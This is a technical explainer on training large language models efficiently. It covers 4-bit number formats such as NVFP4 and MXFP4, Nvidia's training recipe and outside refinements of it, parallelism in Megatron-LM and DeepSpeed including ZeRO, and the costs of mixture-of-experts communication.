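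Nvidia, which supplied DeepSeek's chips, also used DeepSeek's method, with the same two group sizes, for the FP8 run that served as a baseline for its 4-bit experiments. DeepSeek had asked chip makers for more precise running totals and for circuits that apply a separate scale to each group of numbers. Nvidia had already announced the scaling circuits for Blackwell, so the request cannot have prompted them.

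### Scaling in small blocks

The industry had meanwhile standardised scaling by small groups, under the name microscaling. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, through which technology companies share hardware designs, published a specification developed jointly by AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Its formats, whose names begin with MX, divide a matrix into blocks of 32 numbers. The numbers in each block share an 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. In MXFP4, the 4-bit format, each number is one of the E2M1 values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives).

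NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses the same E2M1 values as MXFP4 but groups them in blocks of 16. Each block has an E4M3 scale, which can take values between the powers of two. E4M3 covers a much narrower range than the MX scale, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix, or tensor, to bring the block scales into E4M3's range. Including its share of the block scale, each number takes 4.5 bits, compared with 4.25 in MXFP4.

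The finer scale matters most for the largest number in a block. Suppose that number is 3.3, and leave the tensor's scale at 1. Ideally the software would divide the block by 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55, so that 3.3 became exactly 6. The two formats can only approximate this:

NVFP4: the nearest E4M3 scale is 0.5625; 3.3 ÷ 0.5625 = 5.87, which rounds to 6; the stored value is 6 × 0.5625 = 3.375

MXFP4: the next power of two above 0.55 is 1; 3.3 ÷ 1 = 3.3, which rounds to 3; the stored value is 3 × 1 = 3

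Storing 3.3 gives an error of about 2% in NVFP4 and 9% in MXFP4. Nvidia rounds the MXFP4 scale up to 1 because rounding it down to 0.5 would turn 3.3 into 6.6, which exceeds the format's maximum of 6. With a scale of 1, no number in the block uses the values 4 and 6. MXFP4 also rounds a 0.2 in the same block to 0, while NVFP4 stores it as 0.28. But MXFP4 is more accurate for some numbers, such as a 1 in this block, which it stores exactly and NVFP4 stores as 1.125.

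Nvidia tested both formats on a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Compared with BF16, the final loss was about 1.5% worse with NVFP4 and about 2.5% worse with MXFP4. The MXFP4 run needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. Because Blackwell multiplies equally fast in both formats, reaching the same loss with MXFP4 costs close to 36% more. Nvidia had an interest in the result and had developed its training recipe around NVFP4, which may have put MXFP4, the shared standard, at a disadvantage. But *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and Red Hat AI, also treats NVFP4 as the more accurate format and cites two groups besides Nvidia in support.

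### The recipe for 4-bit training

NVFP4 is a better format, but it still needs precautions. In Nvidia's experiments, training diverged when every linear layer (the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation) used NVFP4 without them. The loss rose instead of falling, and the model was ruined. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends four precautions.

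In 4-bit training, developers should keep about 15% of the linear layers in a wider format such as BF16. Most of these should be at the end of the network, where the layers turned out to need more range and precision than 4 bits provide.

A random Hadamard transform reduces outliers by adding and subtracting 16 numbers in different combinations, which spreads an outlier over all of them. If one of the numbers is 8 and the rest are 0, the transform turns them into sixteen numbers of size 2, which fit a 4-bit format much better. Applying the same transform to both matrices in a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged. The transform can also create an outlier, since sixteen 2s would become one 8 and fifteen 0s. Randomly flipping signs beforehand makes this unlikely. Nvidia uses the transform only on the inputs to the multiplication that computes the gradients of the weights (the parameters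 of the linear layers), because elsewhere it didn't help or made things worse.

For weights, Nvidia uses square blocks of 16 × 16 that each share one scale. Training uses each weight matrix in the forward pass to make a prediction and again, transposed, in the backward pass to compute the gradients. If the blocks were rows of 16 numbers, a weight would belong to a different block in each pass and might round to different values. The gradients would then be for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Square blocks avoid this, but each scale has to cover 256 weights instead of 16.

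The remaining precaution is stochastic rounding of gradients. A gradient of 2.2 lies between the E2M1 values 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding always gives 2, so the same gradient over a thousand steps adds up to 2,000 instead of 2,200. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with 20% probability and 2 otherwise, so the total comes out close to 2,200. Each number is less accurate on average, but the errors largely cancel. Nvidia found that using stochastic rounding for weights and activations, where the accuracy of each number matters more, made training diverge.

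Most of these ideas were already public. Nvidia credits earlier papers for the Hadamard transform and stochastic rounding, and says its square blocks are similar to DeepSeek's. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* that researchers at Amazon had already used both the transform and stochastic rounding for training with MXFP4.

Nvidia's main contribution was to find out which combination of precautions works in a long training run. Starting from a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 3.4 trillion tokens, Nvidia removed the precautions one at a time, and each removal made the loss worse. Tests on small models would have missed some of these effects. The size of the transform and its random signs made no difference on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but both mattered on the larger one. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training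 a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $1.1 million at the earlier illustrative rates. Nvidia did this run in both NVFP4 and FP8 and published the comparison, so its customers don't have to pay for their own runs to learn whether the recipe is safe.

### How well 4-bit training works

The long NVFP4 run's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for most of training. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the model scored 62.58% with NVFP4 and 62.62% with FP8. With NVFP4 it did slightly better in mathematics but worse in programming, where it averaged 56.67%, against 59.52% for FP8. Nvidia suspects the programming gap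 is noise, because the score on one of the two programming tests dropped at the last checkpoint.

In Nvidia's comparison of the 4-bit formats, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more tokens. If the same rate applied here, closing the 1.5% gap in loss with more training could use up much of what 4-bit arithmetic saves over FP8. Nvidia found that switching the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training took less compute. This reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with only about 6% of all the computation done in the wider format.

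The study does not show that 4-bit training is faster, because it only simulated 4-bit arithmetic, much as the FP8 paper had relied on simulation three years before. Nvidia disclosed a few months later, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), that the study's software rounded numbers to NVFP4 and then multiplied them in BF16. For the Nemotron 3 models, Nvidia used real 4-bit multiplication. It measured a loss gap to BF16 below 1% on the smallest model, Nano, and below 0.6% on a larger one. It also added exceptions to the recipe, keeping one kind of layer in 8 bits because up to 40% of the numbers there turned into zeros in NVFP4.

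The largest test so far is Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens with 4-bit kernels that anyone can use through Transformer Engine. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia compared 4-bit training with BF16 without training a second copy of the model. The company continued training in BF16 from three points in the run, for 74 billion tokens each, and compared the loss with that of the 4-bit run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%.

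A gap is most likely to appear while the learning rate is falling, which is when the difference grew in the 12-billion-parameter run, but none of Ultra's three branches seems to cover that phase. The branches from 5 and 10 trillion tokens ended with gaps of 0.33% and 0.34%. These are probably better estimates than the 0.03% from the 16-trillion-token branch, where the gap was small because the BF16 and NVFP4 versions were both diverging by then.

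Training diverged twice, and around 8 trillion tokens Nvidia traced the problem to adding up the gradients of the output layer in BF16. Its engineers had switched these sums from FP32 to reduce communication between chips. BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. This rounding erased small but necessary contributions. Training recovered after Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint and returned to FP32 for these sums.

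Around 16 trillion tokens the model diverged again, and Nvidia never found out why. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, but going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate from there did, though it also meant ending the run at 20 trillion tokens. That BF16 didn't help suggests the 4-bit arithmetic in use at that point was not the cause, but it doesn't rule out damage from the trillions of tokens already trained in 4-bit. Activations in some early layers had been growing abnormally since about 7.5 trillion tokens, and only a full BF16 run could show whether this would have happened without 4-bit training.

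### Outsiders test and change the recipe

Within months of Nvidia's first NVFP4 study, researchers elsewhere had proposed changes to its recipe. Panferov and colleagues replaced stochastic rounding with a method that rotates 128 numbers at a time with a random Hadamard transform, rounds them to the nearest value, and then adjusts each block's scale so that the result is correct on average. Only the 8-bit scales still need stochastic rounding. On normally distributed numbers, the average squared error is 60% lower than with ordinary stochastic rounding and barely higher than with rounding to the nearest value.

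In *TetraJet-v2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that Nvidia's recipe is not truly 4-bit training, because some layers stay in BF16. They put all linear layers in NVFP4 and traced much of the remaining loss gap to BF16 training to oscillation. Late in training, a weight's master copy may hover around 0.25, halfway between the 4-bit values 0 and 0.5. Tiny updates flip the 4-bit version back and forth, so the model never settles. Their software detects such weights and moves the master copy to the 4-bit value it currently rounds to. Together with better handling of outliers, this halved the gap on average.

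Dong and colleagues found that outliers move around early in training but later settle in a few fixed channels, or columns of the activation matrix. Software can therefore correct rounding errors in these channels without searching for the channels at every step. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this correction and extra precision for a few sensitive operations reduced the loss gap from 0.94% to 0.58%.

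Nvidia employees then worked with the ISTA and Red Hat researchers behind Quartet II on *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026). They combined Nvidia's recipe with the new rounding method for gradients and a technique that chooses between two scales for each block. After a trillion tokens, the gap to BF16 was below 0.81% on a mixture-of-experts model and below 1.2% on a model with 8 billion parameters. These gaps were 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's original recipe. On most benchmarks, however, the two recipes' scores differed no more than scores from repeated runs of the same recipe.

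When Agrusa and colleagues also tried the improved recipe with every linear layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. This weakens the case for all-4-bit training, although they did not test Chen and colleagues' cure for oscillation. However, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports about 4.5 trillion tokens of NVFP4 training with none of the first or last layers exempted. The model's unusual architecture, which controls the sizes of vectors, may explain why this worked.

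Short tests can also make the wrong recipe look best. For the mixture-of-experts model, Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. The table shows that two of the university-led studies stopped too early by that standard, though rankings may settle sooner for smaller models.

| Source | Where the researchers work | Largest model | Most tokens |
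|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | Nvidia | 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Nvidia | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion |
| Agrusa and colleagues | Nvidia, ISTA, Red Hat AI | 32 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion |
| Panferov and colleagues | ISTA, Red Hat AI | 1.9 billion | 38 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Tsinghua University, Bosch | 370 million | 212 billion |
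| Dong and colleagues | Two universities in Hong Kong and Guangzhou, Alibaba, University of Toronto | 1.3 billion | 60 billion |

The evidence for NVFP4 on very large models thus comes from the company that sells the chips. Outsiders could in principle repeat the Ultra run using what Nvidia has published, but it would cost about $10 million at the earlier illustrative rates. FP8 had a more independent test, because DeepSeek had no stake in Nvidia's sales and relied on the format for its main model.

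### How long it took, and which chips benefit

DeepSeek-V3 came 27 months after the September 2022 paper on the FP8 format. ETCentric's *Nvidia Introduces New Architecture to Power AI Data Centers* (2022) gave the third quarter of 2022 as the H100's availability date, so customers had to wait much longer for convincing evidence than for the chip.

NVFP4 came into use faster than FP8. Nvidia announced Blackwell in 2024 and introduced the format in June 2025, at first for running finished models. The training recipe followed in September 2025, with support in Transformer Engine. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model came out in 2026, less than a year and a half after the format. By then other developers could use the method without designing anything themselves. *Dory1.0-4B*, for example, used Transformer Engine's NVFP4 recipe and Megatron-LM, with the same training data as Ultra. But NVFP4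 is not yet a default, as FP8 is for many large runs.

Actual speed gains are well below the rated ones. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that NVFP4 made the whole training run about 20% faster than BF16, although the chips' rated speed is at least four times higher. In the cost formula used earlier, utilisation would have dropped to 30% of its former level or less, for instance from 35% to about 10%, because the rest of the work did not speed up to match and converting numbers to 4 bits takes time. The 20% gain cuts the cost by 17%. Chen and colleagues claim a larger improvement, 1.67 times the speed of FP8, but for their own method and kernels. Panferov and colleagues report up to 4.2 times the speed of BF16, but for kernels rather than a whole training run. Larger models probably gain more than Dory did, because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications.

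All these gains depend on the chip. The A100 has no FP8 circuits, and the H100 has none for 4-bit floating-point numbers. A developer with older chips can simulate NVFP4's rounding, as Nvidia did in its first study, but the multiplication runs no faster. AMD's recent chips also support microscaling formats, so techniques such as stochastic rounding and Hadamard transforms can work on them too, but Nvidia's NVFP4 kernels do not.

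## How Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed split a model across many chips

Faster arithmetic saves little if chips wait for one another, and how long they wait depends largely on how developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of them. Two free libraries, Nvidia's Megatron-LM (2019) and Microsoft's DeepSpeed (2020), made the main ways of dividing it available to everyone.

### Why one chip is not enough

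Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that training GPT-3 on a single V100, then Nvidia's main training chip, would take about 288 years. Using more chips shortens the time, but the model also has to fit in their memory.

Most of the memory holds things other than the model itself. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. In mixed-precision training, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count these bytes for each parameter:

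2 (16-bit parameter) + 2 (16-bit gradient) + 4 (32-bit master copy) + 4 + 4 (the two averages) = 16 bytes

The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up 3 GB as a finished model but 24 GB during training. Activations for a batch of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens take up another 60 GB. Developers can reduce that to about 8 GB by discarding most activations and recomputing them in the backward pass, but this requires about a third more computation. A model with 175 billion parameters needs 2.8 terabytes before counting any activations, which is the entire memory of 35 chips with 80 GB each.

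### Dividing the examples, the matrices and the layers

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. At the end of each step, the chips average their gradients so every copy gets the same update. This is simple and fast, but it doesn't work when the model is too big for one chip. It also cannot use more chips than there are sequences in a batch, and very large batches can slow learning.

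Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer across chips. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) presented a way to do this with little communication. About half of a Transformer layer is a block that computes f(XA)B, where X is the input, A and B are large matrices, and f is a nonlinear function.

Suppose two chips split A by rows. Each chip can then compute only a part of every sum in XA, and the chips must add their parts before applying f. If the parts of one sum are 3 and −2, the correct result is f(1), which is 0.84 for the function in Megatron-LM. Applying f to each part separately and adding the results would give 2.95. Splitting A by columns avoids the problem, because each chip gets complete sums, though only for half of the columns. The chips then split B by rows, so that each one already has the numbers its rows of B need:

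chip 1: Z₁ = f(XA₁)B₁

chip 2: Z₂ = f(XA₂)B₂

both chips: Z = Z₁ + Z₂

Only the last line requires the chips to communicate. The backward pass needs one more exchange of sums, for the gradients of X. The rest of the layer is the attention block, which relates tokens to one another. It consists of independent units called heads, so each chip can take some of them. The chips again exchange sums once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, for a total of four exchanges per layer.

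The chips are usually idle during these exchanges, so tensor parallelism needs very fast links. Links within a server are fast enough, but those between servers are much slower. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' cluster, a link carried 300 GB per second inside a server and 12.5 GB per second between servers. When they used Megatron-LM to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each chip reached less than 5% of its peak speed.

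Pipeline parallelism divides the model between layers instead. Each chip or server holds a group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its activations to the next, so data crosses the network only between stages. Narayanan and colleagues' formulas imply that if eight chips split each layer and each stage has eight layers, a chip sends 28 times as much data for tensor parallelism as for pipeline parallelism.

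Pipelines waste time in another way. The last stage has nothing to do until the first examples reach it, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to come back. Developers therefore cut each batch into microbatches, so that several stages can work at once. With p stages and m microbatches,

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ m

With eight stages and a single microbatch, a chip is idle for seven times as long as it works. With 64 microbatches, the idle time falls to 11% of the working time. But GPipe, an early schedule from Google, ran all the forward passes before any backward pass, so chips had to store activations for every microbatch. A later schedule alternates between forward and backward passes, so each chip stores activations for at most as many microbatches as there are stages.

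Narayanan and colleagues shortened the idle time further by giving each chip several small groups of layers. A chip might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Using two groups per chip halves the idle time but doubles the data that passes between stages. This arrangement raised throughput by 10% or more in the best cases.

Large runs combine all three methods. To train a model with a trillion parameters, Narayanan and colleagues split each layer among the 8 chips of a server, divided the layers into 64 stages, and ran 6 copies of the model, which took 8 × 64 × 6 = 3,072 chips. Each chip held 1/512 of a copy, or about 31 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. They recommend using tensor parallelism up to the number of chips in a server, adding pipeline stages until the model fits, and devoting the remaining chips to data parallelism. In their tests, poor combinations of tensor and pipeline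 parallelism cut throughput by up to half, even on a fast network.

### ZeRO and the memory arithmetic

Microsoft's ZeRO method, the core of DeepSpeed, removes the duplication in data parallelism, where each of N chips stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. ZeRO divides these bytes among the chips in three cumulative stages. The table shows the result for P parameters and for Rajbhandari and colleagues' example of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips.

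| What the chips divide | Bytes per chip | Example | Numbers each chip communicates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16P | 120 GB | 2P |
| Optimiser state (stage 1) | 4P + 12P/N | 31.4 GB | 2P |
| Gradients as well (stage 2) | 2P + 14P/N | 16.6 GB | 2P |
| Parameters as well (stage 3) | 16P/N | 1.9 GB | 3P |

In stage 1, each chip still stores every 16-bit parameter and gradient, which takes 4 × 7.5 = 30 GB. Its share of the optimiser state adds 12 × 7.5 ÷ 64 = 1.4 GB.

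ZeRO's first two stages need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, which already averages gradients in two steps. Each chip collects and adds up one share of the gradients, then sends the finished share to all the others. Each step moves about P numbers per chip, where P is the number of parameters in the model. Under ZeRO, each chip instead uses its finished share to update the matching parameters, then sends those parameters in place of the gradients.

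In stage 3, each chip stores only part of the model, so it must fetch the missing parameters one layer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the steps for PyTorch's version. The chips gather a layer's parameters, do the forward calculation and discard the parameters outside their own share. In the backward pass, they gather the parameters again, compute the gradients and sum them across chips, and each chip keeps the sums for its own share. Transferring the parameters twice and the gradients once makes a total of 3P. With 16-bit numbers, this is 45 GB per step in the example instead of 30 GB.

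ZeRO appeals to developers because they don't have to rewrite their models to use it. Rajbhandari and colleagues used only its first two stages to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 chips without tensor or pipeline parallelism, whereas plain data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters. They calculated, but did not test, that stage 3 could fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 chips. Microsoft added that stage to DeepSpeed later.

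Stage 3's 50% increase in communication can slow training considerably on many chips. Narayanan and colleagues compared stage 3 with their own combination of methods on a GPT-3-sized model, keeping the batch at 1,536 sequences. Speeds are in teraFLOP/s, or 10¹² operations per second.

| Chips | Speed per chip, ZeRO stage 3 | Speed per chip, Megatron-LM | Days for 300 billion tokens, ZeRO stage 3 | Days for 300 billion tokens, Megatron-LM |
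|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 | 153 | 90 | 84 |
| 768 | 88 | 149 | 74 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 44 | 141 | 74 | 23 |

On 1,536 chips, each chip processes only one sequence per step but still has to collect all 175 billion parameters twice. Going from 768 chips to 1,536 doubles the cost of training and saves no time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZeRO, because most of the people who ran the tests worked at Nvidia and they did not try combining stage 3 with tensor parallelism, which they acknowledge might have scaled better. On 384 chips, ZeRO, the easy method, was only 6% slower, and few developers outside the large companies train on more chips than that.

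### Utilisation in 2019 and now

Shoeybi and colleagues trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s at a total of 15.1 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second). That is about 29 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 23% of peak. Rajbhandari and colleagues reached 38 teraFLOP/s per V100 with a 100-billion-parameter model by combining ZeRO with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism. They describe this as a tenfold speedup over Megatron-LM alone, which had to run tensor parallelism between servers at that model size.

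Narayanan and colleagues report 163 teraFLOP/s per chip for the trillion-parameter model of 2021, or 52% of the A100's peak. This figure is inflated relative to later ones because it counts recomputing activations as useful work, which means eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six. On the usual count, utilisation was 39%.

The current documentation, Nvidia's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, gives utilisation of 41% for the smallest model tested on H100s and 47–48% for the largest, on up to 6,144 chips. Nvidia's product page has a similar table, with values from 42% to 50%. Utilisation rose from 39% to 47% over several years of engineering, even though the H100 is about three times as fast as the A100, so the software has to supply it with data three times as quickly just to keep utilisation level. Chips still spend more time waiting when there are more of them. When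 Nvidia spread a GPT-3-sized model over 4,608 H100s instead of 96, with the same batch size, utilisation fell from 47% to 42%. All these figures are from benchmarks that Nvidia stopped before the models had finished training.

Nvidia now publishes such results for each release of its software. In June 2026, its *Performance* page listed training speeds for Llama 3.1 405B of 326 tokens per second per chip on H100s in FP8, 1,048 on the newer GB300 in FP8, and 1,413 on the GB300 in NVFP4. The H100 figure corresponds to about 41% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Switching the GB300 from 8 to 4 bits makes training 35% faster, although the chip's rated speed triples. For Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model, NVFP4 is under 3% faster than a microscaling 8-bit format.

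*MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained a model with 175 billion parameters up to 1.34 times as fast with its private software as with Megatron-LM. That means about a quarter fewer chip-hours, which saves a lot of money on a large run, but a competitor using the free library could make up the difference in speed by renting a third more chips. The largest single gain in ByteDance's breakdown came from letting chips communicate while they compute. By July 2024, Megatron Core, the successor to Megatron-LM's central code, also overlapped gradient communication with computation. Nvidia measured a 34% gain in throughput from this in one test with a 15-billion-parameter model.

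### How the methods moved between projects

Both libraries drew on ideas from outside the companies that made them. Shoeybi and colleagues acknowledge that they used insights similar to those behind Google's Mesh-TensorFlow. But Mesh-TensorFlow and GPipe required developers to rewrite their models and rely on special software that was still unfinished. Megatron-LM needed only a few extra operations in ordinary PyTorch code, which helps explain why it caught on. Researchers from Stanford and Microsoft worked with Nvidia on the 2021 version of Megatron-LM.

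ZeRO reached PyTorch as Fully Sharded Data Parallel. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people at Meta, calls the original version "an effective implementation of ZeRO". According to *LoCo* (2024), a paper on compressing the data that chips exchange, the method became the default for training large models and is part of both Megatron-LM and PyTorch. Nvidia also added a divided optimiser state, the idea behind ZeRO's first stage, to version 0.6 of Megatron Core.

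Tensor parallelism moved in the opposite direction, from Nvidia to PyTorch. TorchTitan, a training system that Meta published with the paper, splits layers with PyTorch functions called ColwiseParallel and RowwiseParallel, named after the column and row splits in Megatron-LM. Developers can now get the main methods of both 2019 papers from Nvidia or from PyTorch, so the methods would remain available even if Nvidia or Microsoft closed its own library.

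In January 2024, Nvidia moved Megatron-LM's main capabilities into Megatron Core, a set of components that others can use to build their own training software, and kept Megatron-LM as a collection of ready-made scripts. Nvidia's NeMo platform builds on Megatron Core. Nvidia also counts Colossal-AI and Hugging Face's Accelerate among the frameworks built on Megatron-LM. This slightly overstates Accelerate's reliance on Megatron-LM, which it offers as one option alongside DeepSpeed and PyTorch's own method. Since December 2025, Nvidia has developed Megatron Core in public on the code-sharing site GitHub.

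Developers who find Megatron-LM too complicated can use TorchTitan, OLMo-core from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, or Hugging Face's Nanotron. Companies also use this free code in private systems. Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, built its internal pretraining library from a copy of TorchTitan, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025).

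### What packaging adds to a paper

A published idea can take very little code. Tensor parallelism needs two communication operations, and Shoeybi and colleagues print one of them in six lines. Megatron-LM now has about 269,000 lines, of which 93,000 are core code, and DeepSpeed has 194,000, according to Liang and colleagues. Their own TorchTitan has only 9,000 because it relies on PyTorch for parallelism, and the count excludes PyTorch.

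Much of the remaining code handles problems that a paper can leave out. Chips regularly fail during large training runs, so the software has to save the run's state often and restart quickly. Nvidia claims that version 0.7 of Megatron Core cut the time lost saving a 340-billion-parameter model by a factor of 42, compared with PyTorch's standard function. Megatron Core can also resume a run with different degrees of tensor and pipeline parallelism, for instance after the developer gets more chips. Other code converts finished models between Nvidia's format and Hugging Face's, or tests whether a change to one component has broken another.

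A package also saves its users from making many decisions. By default, TorchTitan divides a model's parameters among all available chips. For every result on its performance page, Nvidia lists the batch size and how many ways it divided the model, and it publishes the recipe. A developer training a model like Llama 3.1 405B on 256 GB300s can start from 4-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, with four groups of layers per chip, instead of searching for a good combination. In a comment that Nvidia used for promotion, an engineer at the software company Codeium said the company kept up with the latest techniques "by simply turning on a flag in the library".

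Someone then has to maintain the package for years. In March 2026, for example, Nvidia announced that Megatron Core would drop support for an old version of Python, and every project that depends on the library had to do the same.

Packaging affects how long a laboratory benefits from a secret method after someone else rediscovers it. If the rediscovery appears only in a paper, it helps teams that can implement and debug the method themselves. Once Nvidia or Meta has added the method to a library, anyone who installs the next version can use it. A laboratory could therefore keep some of its lead for a while after a method becomes public, but would lose most of it soon after a supplier decides to support the method.

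### What still takes skill

Hugging Face's playbook describes how a small, experienced team trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. The main run used 384 H100s for 30 days, or 276,480 chip-hours. Test runs took another 115,200 chip-hours, and recovering from an unexpected problem took 46,080. Test runs and recovery therefore accounted for 37% of the spending on chips.

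The problem appeared only at full scale, and the team had to restart after a trillion tokens. The playbook also warns of "the subtle tensor parallelism bug" that can spoil a run without a visible error. Small tests easily miss such bugs. Hugging Face's standard test model had a billion parameters and needed only data parallelism, so tests with it could not have exposed mistakes in how the software split a layer.

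Average utilisation was also far below Nvidia's benchmarks. It was about 20% of the H100's 16-bit peak over 276,480 chip-hours, using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Utilisation was higher during training itself, because the chip-hours include some downtime and the rule of thumb leaves out part of the computation. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users get much less out of their chips than suppliers' published figures indicate.

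Hugging Face rates Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed as hard for beginners, and says that even the simpler TorchTitan and Nanotron require some knowledge of parallelism. Published settings help only a developer whose model, chips and network resemble the supplier's. A developer who rents servers with slow connections between them has to work out a new way to split the model, and may find that none works well.

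Few people need this skill, however. Dozens of contributors spent a year building the training software, tokeniser and dataset for BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3 released in 2022. Hugging Face now thinks two or three people with enough chips could pretrain a model like Llama 3. It presumably means people like its own engineers, who have been training open models since BLOOM.

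## Mixture-of-experts models and expert parallelism

Tensor and pipeline parallelism suit networks in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small part of the network. This saves most of the arithmetic, but chips have to send tokens to one another in almost every layer. Without special software, they can spend more time sending tokens than calculating. Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Nvidia have all published such software since 2020, and most of it is free.

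### Four steps in every layer

An ordinary Transformer layer has an attention block followed by a block of two large matrices. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the two large matrices with many smaller pairs, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. Nvidia's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (March 2026) divides the layer's work into four steps: route, dispatch, compute and combine.

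To route a token, the router multiplies x, the list of numbers that represents the token, by a small matrix W. It then converts the results into one probability per expert:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

The softmax function makes all the values positive and scales them to add up to 1. The router keeps only the K experts with the highest probabilities. In the dispatch step, the chip sends copies of the token to the chips that hold those experts. Each expert then computes its result, and in the combine step the results travel back to the token's original chip, which adds them up:

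output = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the K chosen experts

If K is 2 and the top two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's result plus 0.3 times the second's. The other experts don't run for this token. In DeepSeek-V3, each of 58 layers has 256 experts, 8 of which run for a given token, and a shared expert that processes every token.

The number of operations per token therefore depends on the number of active parameters. By Nvidia's count, DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, including 14 billion in a module that predicts additional tokens, but only 37 billion are active for each token. Training takes about 6 × 37 billion = 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A model that used all 685 billion parameters for every token would need over 18 times as many.

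Chips have to store all of a model's experts, including those a given token doesn't use. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 11 terabytes of memory during training, which would fill 137 chips with 80 GB each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on eight. Developers therefore have to spread DeepSeek-V3 over many chips, even though each token requires little computation.

Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different chips. With 64 chips, each chip holds 4 of a layer's 256 experts. Tensor parallelism would instead split the experts' matrices, which are already small, into pieces too small to multiply efficiently.

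The attention blocks have no experts, so their work has to be divided among chips differently. Older software tied the two divisions together. In one of Nvidia's examples, splitting long sequences among 8 chips for attention and the experts among 8 chips used to require at least 64 chips. Megatron Core's "Parallel Folding" lets the same 8 chips do both, which matters most to developers who have few chips.

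### What it costs to move the tokens

For each dispatch, a chip sends approximately

T × K × h × (EP − 1) ÷ EP

numbers. T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and EP the number of chips that share the experts. The last factor leaves out copies whose expert is on the same chip. With 4,096 tokens, 8 experts per token, a length of 7,168 and 64 chips, this comes to

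4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 63 ÷ 64 ≈ 231 million numbers

or 462 MB in BF16. The combine step sends about as much back.

Sending 462 MB takes about 9.2 milliseconds at 50 GB per second, a typical speed for links between machines. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips with links that carry about 900 GB per second in each direction, so the same transfer takes 0.5 milliseconds.

DeepSeek-V3 needs two transfers per mixture-of-experts layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 232 in total. At 9.2 milliseconds each, they take about 2.1 seconds for every 4,096 tokens. The arithmetic for those tokens takes about 1.1 seconds on an H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit peak. According to Nvidia, unoptimised transfers take up 40–60% of training time when the experts are spread over several H100 machines, and around 20% when they are all within one NVL72.

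Nvidia also measured dispatch times with the same number of tokens per chip, the same token length and 256 experts. The table compares the times, in milliseconds, for the standard method and HybridEP, Nvidia's software for expert parallelism.

| Chips sharing the experts | H100, standard | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard | GB200, HybridEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
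| 16 | 5.77 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 8.06 | 3.06 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 9.16 | 4.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

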